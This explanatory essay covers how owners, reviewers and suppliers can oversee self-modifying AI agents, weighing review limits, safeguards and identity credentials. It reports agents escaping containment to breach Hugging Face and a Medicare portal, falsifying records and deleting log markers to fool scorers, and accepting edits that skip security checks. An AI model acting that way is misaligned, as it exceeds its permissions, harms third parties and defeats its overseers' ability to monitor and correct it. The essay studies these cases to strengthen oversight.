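A client who pays for a bad repair usually can't switch off the agent that made it. That is up to the agent's owner, or whoever else is responsible for it. That person has to notice that the agent has changed, understand what the change does, decide whether to allow it, and reverse it if it is harmful. Each step takes time, during which the agent can keep working and changing itself.

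### Noticing, understanding, deciding and reversing

Suppose the freelancing agent adds a line to its prompt telling it to skip security checks on jobs worth less than $50. Its owner will notice only if some record shows the new line. Software can easily list every altered line, but if the agent saves 300 harmless notes the same day, the owner may overlook the one that matters. The agent could also add the line, use it for an hour and delete it before the evening check. If the agent can edit its own logs, as one Darwin Gödel Machine agent did, the list may be incomplete. A copy of the agent on a server that the owner doesn't know about won't appear in the owner's records.

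Governments have even less information. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that leading AI developers don't systematically report how much of their research they have automated, in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND.

To understand the new line, the owner has to predict how the agent will behave with it. Hyperagents, which can edit their own improvement procedure, make this harder. Zhang and colleagues designed the meta agent to propose changes that might help only many generations later, so a reviewer would have to predict the agent's future edits as well as its present behaviour. Testing can help, but if a test takes a day and the agent changes every hour, the result describes the agent as it was 24 versions ago. Copies with different memories may also need separate tests.

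Investigators need much more than the altered files to find out why an agent misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR thinks outside researchers should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. An owner whose agent runs on a rented model can't do most of this.

An owner who has to make 200 of these decisions in a day will approve many of them after a glance, even though each is only a choice to allow or forbid a line. If changes take effect immediately, the agent follows each new line until the owner decides, so delay has the same effect as permission. An approval gate would prevent this by holding each change until somebody accepts it, but the agent would have to wait.

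Deleting the line restores the old instructions but doesn't repair the insecure code that clients have already received. The agent may also have built later changes on top of the line, in which case the owner may have to give up good changes along with the bad one. If the agent has copied itself, the owner has to find every copy that inherited the line. A missed copy could bring the fault back if it makes a profit and multiplies.

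### When changes outnumber reviewers

Suppose that a company's agents propose 200 changes to themselves each day, people have time to review 50, and the other 150 take effect without review. If reviewers choose at random, they see one in four harmful changes. If they recognise 80 per cent of the harmful changes they see, then

chance that a harmful change passes = 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8

On average, eight of ten harmful changes pass. More skilful reviewers would barely help, because even perfect reviewers would miss the 7.5 they never saw. Reviewers could look at 100 changes by spending half as long on each, but they would catch more harmful changes only if they still recognised more than 40 per cent of those they saw.

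Prioritizing riskier changes for review would help more. Suppose that software ranks the changes by risk, with those that affect spending or permissions near the top, and that the top 50 include eight of the ten harmful changes. Reviewers would then catch 6.4 harmful changes on average, and 3.6 would pass. Over time, though, the harmful changes that survive will tend to be ones the software ranks as safe.

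The company could instead hold back every change until someone reviews it. The queue would then grow by 150 changes a day, reaching 4,500 after 30 days. The reviewers would need another 90 days to clear it, even if the agents proposed nothing new.

When a harmful change passes review, later versions can inherit it before anyone finds it. If a new generation appears every hour and finding the flaw takes five days, 120 generations may inherit it. Published systems have been slower. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 new agents, a rate of about 29 every five days, and not all of them would descend from a given flawed agent.

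The number of generations also matters less than the number of agents still running. If each version replaces the last, the owner has only one agent to repair after 120 generations. But if a flawed agent and all its descendants copy themselves once a day, there will be 32 of them after five days, and the owner will have to find them all. Reviewers fall behind in this example even though the agents never get faster at producing changes, so self-sustaining acceleration isn't required.

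### Code review at one company

Ordinary software development offers some evidence of what happens when proposed changes multiply faster than reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before the author merges it into the main code.

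The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By the end of the study, it labelled about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI. Review changed a great deal:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests (relative) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (relative) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
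| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests, but about 2.4 times as many as before, because the total had roughly tripled. The number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Much of the extra reviewing was also superficial. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Over the same period, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

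The study by He and colleagues found no sign of the large increase in faults getting through review that the worked example implies. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work, usually a sign that something had gone wrong, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

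This is evidence against the idea that quality collapses once people stop reading everything. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have found, or human review may never have prevented many. But someone has to notice a fault before anyone can revert it, so less scrutiny could itself keep the revert rate down. He and colleagues add that reverts don't capture every defect or show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

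Review also teaches colleagues how the code works. If they stop reading it closely, fewer of them will understand it when something goes wrong, and the revert rate doesn't measure this loss. In an agent that rewrites itself, a fault in the code could also affect how the agent writes its next change. This didn't normally happen in this study, because the developers used AI to write products rather than the AI itself.

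### Whether AI reviewers close the gap

An AI reviewer could read all 200 changes every day. If it recognised 60 per cent of the ten harmful ones, it would miss four. People who then checked 50 of the remaining changes at random would catch about one more, so about three would pass instead of eight. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the AI reviewer raises no false alarms and that people recognise the faults it missed as reliably as any others.

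A second AI reviewer would help only if it missed different changes from the first. Two reviewers that each catch 60 per cent would together catch 84 per cent if their errors were independent, but only 60 per cent if they missed the same changes.

Research on scientific peer review suggests that AI reviewers are more alike in their criticisms than human reviewers are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with the help of 45 expert scientists. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for two people and 5.1 per cent for a person and an AI. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83 per cent of the parts that a human panel criticised, but made only 46.3 per cent of the panel's specific criticisms.

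The AI reviewers also found real problems that people had missed, and 81.8 per cent of the points only they raised were correct. The results therefore support adding an AI reviewer to a human panel more than replacing the panel with several AIs. They are only indirect evidence that AI reviewers share blind spots, because they measure shared criticisms rather than shared mistakes.

Researchers had mixed opinions of the AI reviews they received in a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 per cent of respondents found the reviews useful, but 49.4 per cent agreed that the reviews missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8 per cent said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

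A reviewer that makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks is an even bigger problem when the agent can modify itself. Shared mistakes are most likely when both run on the same model, since the misunderstanding that led the agent to write a bad change may also lead the reviewer to accept it. Reviewers that run on a different model can still repeat the agent's mistakes if they rely on records the agent can edit. And if an agent keeps trying changes until one passes, the changes it keeps will increasingly be those the reviewer misjudges. An owner can reduce these risks by using a different model for the reviewer, keeping logs the agent can't edit, and limiting how many times the agent can resubmit a change. People would still have to check some of the approved changes to find out how often the reviewer is wrong.

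### The Hugging Face incident

In two incidents in 2026, internal OpenAI agents used unauthorised means to complete tasks they had been given. The incidents give an idea of how long people can take to respond to what agents do, though neither was shown to be a case of self-improvement.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

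| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff investigate and advise that the test needn't stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service. It shuts the service down. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
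| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to evidence that its agents were involved. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the remaining versions of the main model involved. |

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* relays that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The victim therefore ended the attack a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

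The main failures came after OpenAI had noticed the problem. One of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and the alert on 27 June came only a day after agents first took control of the internal service. But OpenAI acknowledges that in early July its incident-response leaders didn't realise how significant the agents' communication with one another was. The company fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, and within a day agents had found another way out. OpenAI was also slow to reverse the problem, taking nine days after it had made the connection to find and shut down the last version of the model.

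People struggled to understand the activity partly because there was so much of it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A person spending 30 seconds on each item would need about 73 eight-hour days to review them all. The attack also affected 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

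Both sets of investigators used automated analysis and had some difficulty with it. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events but, according to The Record, complained that the models' safety filters interfered. Wijk and colleagues sorted the agents' messages with an automated classifier, which was especially unreliable at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs.

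An AI reviewer might have caught the attack earlier. OpenAI later ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The system hadn't been active during the tests. This result is encouraging, but OpenAI was checking its own product on an incident it already knew about, and the result doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised. Someone would also have had to act on the flags, and in June staff had received an alert but let the test continue.

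The agents also tried to fool the automated scorer by falsifying records of what they had done. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received. But Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Even a small falsification is a reason not to let an AI reviewer rely on a single record.

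### The Medicare incident

The Australian incident was smaller but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. This happened early on 19 June, Australian time, which is why some accounts date the breach to 18 June.

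OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after a review that covered billions of test and training runs. It told no one in Australia until 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

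Australia's own systems failed to detect that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health portal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it delayed sharing its findings because it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. The company now accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A full account would have been more useful, but until OpenAI sent something, the agency didn't know about the weakness and couldn't begin to fix it.

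Detection in this case took far longer than the five days in the worked example. If an agent produced a new generation every hour, a flaw that went unnoticed for eight weeks could pass to more than 1,300 generations. Two incidents can't establish a typical delay, though, and they may understate it, because nobody can measure the delay for incidents that remain undetected. The Hugging Face attack came to light faster partly because its victim noticed and disclosed it. A harmful change that does no visible damage is more likely to take longer to detect, as in the Medicare case.

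### Commercial pressure on the people in charge

Even an owner who notices and understands a problem may prefer to let the agent keep running, because stopping an agent in an open market usually means losing income. OpenAI's account, though, doesn't attribute its staff's decision on 27 June to commercial pressure.

Suppose a monitor warns the freelancing agent's owner about a recent change, and pausing the agent to investigate would cost $200 in lost work. There is a 5 per cent chance that the change would cause $10,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $500 and pausing is worthwhile overall. But if the owner would pay for only $2,000 of the damage, and clients or strangers would bear the rest, the owner's expected loss is $100, and letting the agent run is cheaper for the owner. Competition makes pausing more expensive, because clients who won't wait can hire another agent and may not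 come back. If a pause cost $600, even an owner who had to pay for all the damage would save money on average by ignoring the warning.

HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent in the Medicare case broke no existing law and that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences for the incident, which Albanese called minor. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and both said they would welcome a law requiring it. They may want this because a company that reports its own failures looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and a law would remove that disadvantage.

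Inside a company, targets can put pressure on reviewers too. In the study by He and colleagues, the goal was measured in merged pull requests. A reviewer who took time to question a change delayed progress towards that goal, and the measure didn't reflect how careful the reviews were. Some companies go further in promoting AI use. According to the study, Shopify made effective use of AI a fundamental expectation of all its staff, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. A reviewer in such a company might hesitate to argue that its agents should slow down, although neither policy prevents careful review.

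Firms also lose money from agents they can't trust. A bad change can lead to refunds, repairs and lost customers, which may cost more than the agent earns. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and stop all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. Days after the Australian incident became public, OpenAI postponed the release of a new model, citing safety concerns, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The incident may not have caused the postponement, but the decision shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a commercial delay. Careful review may also pay for itself if it leads clients to trust an agent with more valuable work.

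This incentive is strongest when failures are visible and customers know whom to blame. OpenAI has a famous name and large customers, so it has a lot to lose from a public failure. Someone who runs 20 freelancing agents under different names has much less to lose, because a client who stops hiring one of them may unknowingly hire another.

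## Limits built into the agent

An owner who can't review every change can still limit which changes the agent can make and how far each one spreads before anyone notices a problem. Most of these safeguards come from ordinary software engineering, and each covers one stage between drafting an edit and using it on real work.

Suppose the freelancing agent has failed several jobs because its code couldn't connect to clients' test servers. When a program opens a secure web address, it checks the server's certificate, a digital document that shows who runs the server. Test servers often have home-made certificates that fail this check, so the agent drafts a new download tool that skips it. The tool would fix the failed jobs, but it would also let an attacker pose as any website the agent connects to. Roesner and Kohno got agents to make nearly the same change. In their main poisoned benchmark,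 every server had an untrusted certificate, so an agent could pass only by skipping the check.

### From draft to test score

The owner can start by limiting which files the agent may write to. If the agent may edit its tools but not its spending cap, the operating system will reject any edit to the cap, so nobody has to judge it. A rule enforced only by the agent's file editor is much weaker, because an agent that can run other commands could get around it. File limits don't stop the download tool, because it belongs in a folder the agent may change.

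Next, the agent tries the tool in an isolated test environment, usually a container, which has its own files and limits on time and memory. If the tool deletes files by mistake, it destroys only copies. Containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face. It also makes tests less realistic because, without internet access, the download tool can connect only to imitation servers.

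An evaluator then scores the new version. It should run under an account that the agent can't use, so that the agent can submit work but can't alter the scoring code. The records that the evaluator reads need the same protection, since one Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) agent beat a check by deleting the log markers that the check relied on. Protecting the evaluator doesn't fix a bad test, and the download tool still gets full marks on a benchmark like Roesner and Kohno's.

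Hidden tests make it harder for an agent to pass by memorising answers, but hiding them properly is difficult. In both Hyperagents and the DGM, each coding task came in a Git repository, which stores a project's past versions as well as its current files. The past versions contained the answers, and Roesner and Kohno saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieve them in some early runs. They fixed the leak by removing the history, and the Hyperagents researchers confirmed the problem. The older models in the original coding experiments may never have exploited the leak.

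A hidden test also becomes less useful each time its score influences which edit is kept. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a separate set of tasks for the final evaluation of Hyperagents. They acknowledge that this doesn't stop agents from exploiting weaknesses in the tasks used during the search.

### Review by AI judges and people

The download tool passed its tests, but someone still has to judge what the score doesn't measure. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), three AI judges with different prompts review every proposed edit. When Roesner and Kohno ran SICA on the model Qwen3.5-397B, all three judges endorsed skipping certificate checks everywhere. They objected only to the edit's complexity and lack of testing. In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called skipping the checks a "security anti-pattern" and proposed restricting it. The judges only asked for simpler wording,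 and the insecure instruction stayed.

Roesner and Kohno then added a judge with orders to veto anything insecure. In the first generation, it approved skipping the check, reasoning that the change applied only to test environments and that the agent would otherwise fail the tests. The resulting agent wrote insecure code for half of a set of new tasks. In the next generation, the judge insisted on trying a secure connection first, and all the solutions were safe. This was a single short run, but it suggests that a reviewer with a specific job helps, though it can still give too much weight to the score. Roesner and Kohno propose that the software enforce a veto regardless of the score.

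They also cite experiments by Shi and colleagues, in which even limited simulated human supervision greatly reduced the loss of safety during self-modification. Simulated supervisors don't get tired or face a queue of 200 changes, though. Real people have to save their attention for the edits that could do the most damage. One reasonable division of the work is this:

| Change | Who should approve it | Why |
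|---|---|---|
| New note in memory | Software, with a person checking a sample | Notes are numerous and easy to delete |
| New tool | A reviewer who didn't write it, and the owner if it uses money or the internet | A mistake in a tool can recur in every later job |
| Wider permissions | The owner, for a limited time | They increase the damage that any later mistake can do |
| Change to the evaluator | Someone who gains nothing from higher scores | It affects which later edits survive |
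| Change to the goal | The owner, after consulting people it could harm | No test score can show that a new goal is the right one |

The agent shouldn't decide which row its own edit belongs to. If it saved "skip certificate checks" as a memory note, the effect would be much the same as adding the download tool, but the note would get far less scrutiny. Shao and colleagues found that notes can weaken an agent's safeguards, so a note that tells the agent how to handle security or payments should go to the same reviewer as a tool.

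### Release, monitoring and rollback

If the owner glances at the download tool and approves it, the agent could still alter the code afterwards. The owner can guard against this by signing the code. A digital signature is a number computed from the exact files and a secret key. A separate launcher checks the signature before it runs a version, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The agent must have no access to the key or the launcher. A valid signature shows that someone approved the files, but the files may still be unsafe. The signature also doesn't cover notes the agent writes later.

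The owner can also release the new version in stages, giving it only a few jobs at first. This limits the number of clients a fault affects, but a small trial can easily miss rare faults. If a fault shows up in one job in 100, a trial of 20 jobs has only an 18 per cent chance of revealing it. For a 95 per cent chance, the owner would need 299 jobs. Even a long trial wouldn't expose the download tool if the owner watched only for failed jobs, because skipping the check causes no visible trouble when the server is genuine.

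Monitoring therefore has to cover specific dangers as well as failures. A program that scans code for known insecure commands would easily find the skipped check, though it might miss a subtler flaw. Agents can also monitor themselves. One hyperagent wrote code to detect lopsided answers, which showed that it was accepting 99 per cent of the papers it reviewed and was right only 49 per cent of the time. After it corrected the bias, its accuracy rose to 63 per cent. Self-monitoring helps with ordinary faults, but an agent that can edit its monitor can also switch it off, so the owner needs a separate monitor outside the agent.

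Once somebody finds the flaw, the owner can roll the agent back to a version from before the edit. To do this, the owner needs to know when the flaw appeared and to have old versions stored where the agent can't change them. The alternative is to keep the flawed agent and let it go on improving itself against better tests. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each of three systems. Each agent then solved ten new tasks three times, and these are the numbers of insecure solutions out of 30:

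| Tests used after contamination | DGM with altered prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests plus one for certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests that penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The tailored tests helped a lot, but Roesner and Kohno already knew which flaw to target. Even then, only Hyperagents deleted the bad instruction. SICA kept a milder version, and the DGM added a safe tool next to the unsafe one. The general security tests probably failed because the certificate task never mentioned a secure connection. Without that cue, the agent passed about half the time by chance, so there was little pressure to remove the habit. An owner with a clean old version should restore it.

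### Safeguards in four systems

Three of the systems described earlier are research projects. The fourth, Automaton, is meant to run in the open economy.

| | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine | Automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where edited code runs | Container | Container without general internet access | Container without any network access | Rented server with a wallet |
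| What the agent can't edit | Diagnosis prompt, choice of parents, tests | Tests, model, number of iterations and usually choice of parents | Search method, tests | Core rules |
| Tests hidden from the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | None described |
| Record of changes | Archive of versions | Archive and public logs | Archive of versions and test runs | Log and Git history |

In all four systems, edits take effect without a person approving each one. This is easier to defend in the research systems, whose agents stay in their containers. Liu and colleagues also gave the Mendel agents read-only access to the host computer's files, but did no dedicated safety audit of the agents that evolved. They warn that if such an agent could reach live systems or outside services, its changes might spread in ways that are hard to trace or reverse, and they call for a new safety review before anyone allows that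 access.

Automaton's agents have that kind of access from the start. Conway Research promises the creator the right to inspect every change, but its documentation doesn't explain what enforces this right or protects the core rules. The change history is stored on the same machine where the agent can run commands, so the agent might be able to rewrite it unless something outside the agent prevents this. Limiting how often the agent can change itself gives the creator more time to react, but a single bad edit can still cause harm.

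### What restrictions cost

Freezing part of an agent can make it much less capable. When Zhang and colleagues froze the hyperagents' improvement procedure, scores fell sharply on paper review and robot reward design.

Other restrictions seem to do little harm to performance. In the experiment that let hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, they started with random choice and reached an average score of 0.491 across the two tasks. Agents whose parents were always chosen at random scored 0.428, and agents with a fixed rule designed by people scored 0.532. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they don't establish that the human rule is better, but they also give an owner no reason to let agents control how parents are chosen.

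A flawed test can also give a safe agent a lower score than an unsafe one. Two DGM runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the poisoned benchmark produced tools that kept certificate checks on by default. Of the five tasks, one of the resulting agents solved one and the other solved two. Agents that ran on Qwen3.5-397B and skipped the checks solved all five, so an owner who kept only the top scorers would have discarded the safe agents.

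None of these experiments involved paying clients, so they can't show how much income an agent would lose while it waited for approval or went through a staged release.

### Capping what an agent can become

The theorem on statistical limits implies that an agent's freedom to change should depend on how much testing its owner can afford. In the simplest case, the permitted edits can produce at most N different versions, and the owner tests them on m independent tasks. A standard result in statistics then gives the number of tasks needed:

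m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²)

With that many tasks, the chance that any version's test score exceeds its true success rate by more than ε is at most δ. This holds even if the agent tries every version on the same tasks and keeps the best. For a margin of 10 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of error, the requirements are:

| What the agent may change | Possible versions | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
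| Five on-off settings | 32 | 324 |
| Twenty on-off settings | About 1 million | 843 |
| 1,000 bytes of free text | 2^8000 | About 277,000 |

These are worst-case figures, and free text will usually need far fewer tasks. Still, they show why a menu of approved tools is easier to test than permission to write anything. The owner could also cap the length of the prompt and list the models that the agent may rent. The drawback is that the agent can't invent something that isn't on the menu.

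An agent that may change only ten lines at a time can still replace a 1,000-line program in 100 edits, so limiting the size of each edit isn't enough. An edit should therefore take effect only if it clearly improves results on fresh tasks and keeps the new version within the overall cap.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, apply the same reasoning to human corrections. If an owner corrects 20 mistakes a month, an agent with plenty of room to change can store each correction as a special case. The owner sees 20 fixed mistakes, but the agent makes similar ones elsewhere. Wang and colleagues propose testing whether a small batch of corrections still changes an agent's behaviour beyond the corrected cases, and reserving some of its capacity for future corrections. The freelancing agent's owner could keep a section of the prompt that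 the agent can't edit, then check whether new instructions there change how it handles unfamiliar jobs.

### Acceptable edits that add up

Approving each edit separately doesn't guarantee that the edits are safe together. Suppose the freelancing agent starts saving clients' full messages so that it can look up their requirements. Later, it adds a tool that posts its records to a public forum when it needs help with a bug. Either edit might be fine by itself, but together they could publish a password that a client sent in a message.

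A reviewer can't check every combination of edits, because 20 edits form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. It is more practical to test the whole new version and compare it with both its immediate parent and the last version that a person examined thoroughly. If each edit is allowed to lower the refusal rate by one percentage point from the parent version, 30 edits could lower it by 30 points. Measuring every new version against the same approved version limits the total loss to one point, apart from errors in the test.

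Some losses wouldn't appear in a test of current behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually gives the corrections less weight. It keeps getting better at its work and behaves acceptably in familiar tests. In their small synthetic study, visible competence barely changed as corrections lost their effect. This shows that the problem is possible but not how often it occurs, and they don't claim to have demonstrated it in deployed agents. An owner could look for it by giving every major version the same corrections and measuring how much each version's behaviour changes.

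### Owners who remove the safeguards

All these safeguards restrict the agent, but none restricts the person who controls the machine. An owner can lift the file restrictions, sign a dangerous version or install a launcher that doesn't check signatures. Sometimes changing the wording is enough, as when Roesner and Kohno made the DGM vulnerable to poisoning by rewriting its diagnosis prompt.

Conway Research publishes Automaton's code under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. Someone could delete the core rules before starting an agent, and its children would then inherit none. The freelancing agent's owner might remove safeguards simply because certificate checks or approval delays were losing the agent jobs.

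On a shared machine, requiring signatures from two people would make it harder for one of them to approve a dangerous version alone. It wouldn't stop an owner who had the agent's files from copying them to another server and running them without the launcher.

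## Rules for the markets, payments and computing that agents use

An owner who copies an agent to another server can leave its safeguards behind, but the agent still needs computing, a way to pay for it, and customers. The companies that supply these can set conditions that don't depend on the owner being careful, honest or alive. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain has no way to register an owner's death, so an agent there would keep trading after its owner died.

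### Who could refuse to serve an agent

A self-funding agent has to get at least four things from other people:

| What it needs | Who could refuse | What they can see | Where else it could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The company that runs the model | Prompts, answers and the paying account | Another supplier, a reseller, or a model with public weights |
| A server | The cloud company | Traffic, computing use and new machines | Another cloud company, or one that takes cryptocurrency |
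| A payment route | Banks, card companies and issuers of digital dollars | Amounts, timing and the accounts involved | A cryptocurrency that no company issues |
| Customers | Marketplaces and clients | Bids, finished work and complaints | Another marketplace, perhaps under a new name |

Some obstacles for agents exist only because companies designed their services for people. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) describe an imaginary founder who has to create an account, enter a credit card and type in a code sent to his phone to buy a web address. They work for a payment company, Fewsats, and want to remove such obstacles so that agents can trade freely. But each obstacle is also a point where a supplier could ask who is responsible for the agent.

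Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid several of them. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to models for cryptocurrency. Nobody can disable the agent's wallet, but many payments use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a fixed value, and the company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze it. Hu and Fangting expect people to control ownerless agents mainly by freezing their money, removing them from websites and refusing them services. An agent could switch to bitcoin, which has no issuer, but the value of its savings would then be less predictable and some clients might not want to pay in bitcoin.

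Suppliers also have to make decisions with incomplete evidence. The company that runs the freelancing agent's model could read a new instruction to skip certificate checks, but wouldn't know whether the owner had approved it. A cloud company might see an account start ten servers in a day, which could mean an agent is copying itself or a business is growing. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, which would catch some agents but also inconvenience some honest customers.

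They conclude that central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out. That seems right, but making them rarer is still useful. Each refusal uses up an agent's time and money, and a lineage that was barely replacing the agents it lost could start to shrink.

### What an ERC-8004 record proves

Suppliers need to tell agents apart to refuse the right ones. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, went live on 29 January 2026. Registration creates a numbered token that belongs to a wallet and points to a file describing the agent and its services. The standard also provides for a register of reviews and a register of independent checks on agents' work.

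A record proves that whoever controlled a certain wallet registered a certain number and linked it to a file. It doesn't prove who that person is, whether the description is true, or whether a working agent exists. Anyone can register, so *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) notes that an entry means little if it costs little to create.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and reviews on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

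| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid reviews from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The software stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a second wallet. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. The scores also aren't comparable, since one reviewer may rate reliability and another speed. Independent checks would be more informative, but Xiong and colleagues found no working register for them.

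An owner can also sell the token, and the reviews go with it. The buyer could then run a different agent under the same number. Self-modification causes a similar problem without a sale. If the freelancing agent installs a download tool that skips certificate checks, it keeps its key, number and reviews even though it is less safe to hire.

Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, tries to tie an agent's identity to its computation. The agent's weights are calculated from its private key, and the blockchain checks them at every step. The agent ran for 2.36 days on a test network, which rejected a substituted set of weights. However, it was a neural network with only 416 fixed weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents built on language models. Such an agent would also lose its identity if it learned by changing its weights.

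### Credentials that lapse when the agent changes

A credential is digital evidence that its holder is allowed to use a service. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes the credentials agents typically hold today as secrets that give broad access to anyone who copies them. A version-linked credential works only for the approved version of an agent.

Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes one way to do this:

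1. A person or organisation approves a model and a set of tools.
2. Software computes a hash of the tools, a short code that changes if any character in them changes. The issuer signs a certificate that contains the hash and the model's name and version.
3. When the agent requests access, the service computes the hash again from the tools the agent now has.
4. If the hashes differ, the service refuses access until somebody approves the new version.

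The new download tool would change the hash, which would suspend the agent's access. But if the agent saved "skip certificate checks" as a memory note, it would keep its access, because Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the hash. Shao and colleagues found that notes alone can weaken an agent's safeguards, so this gap is serious. For tools with secret code, the hash covers only the public description, so a supplier could change the code without changing the hash.

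Including memory would close that gap, but an agent that takes notes all day would then need approval all day. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a compromise. The owner decides in advance which kinds of change a permission can survive, and any other change suspends it. The owner also sets a ceiling:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means whatever is in both sets. If the ceiling allows payments of up to $100 and the agent starts with a limit of $20, a good record could raise its limit to $100 but no higher. The ceiling prevents an agent from using evidence it produced itself to gain unlimited permissions.

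*ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a design for robots, is more permissive. Upgrading a grasping skill from version 1.0 to 1.1 leaves the robot's identity unchanged and its operator's certificate valid, while adding a new skill changes the identity. That is convenient when engineers have tested the upgrade, but an agent that writes its own upgrades could replace a safe download tool with an unsafe one of the same name without changing its identity.

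None of these designs is known to be in use in an open market. Zhou, who works for a technology company, built a prototype that checked a certificate in 97 microseconds and detected seven staged attacks without a false alarm. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a similar check on an agent's model, tools and prompt, but only in a simulation. This check happens once, when a request arrives, so an agent that changed itself afterwards could still complete the task.

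A dishonest owner might also report the hash of the approved version while running a different one. *VET Your Agent* (2025) explains that most existing methods rely on the host computer to report truthfully. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) instead requires a mathematical proof that a particular program produced the output, and changing the program makes the proof fail. Zhou objects that this doesn't cover tools the agent acquires later.

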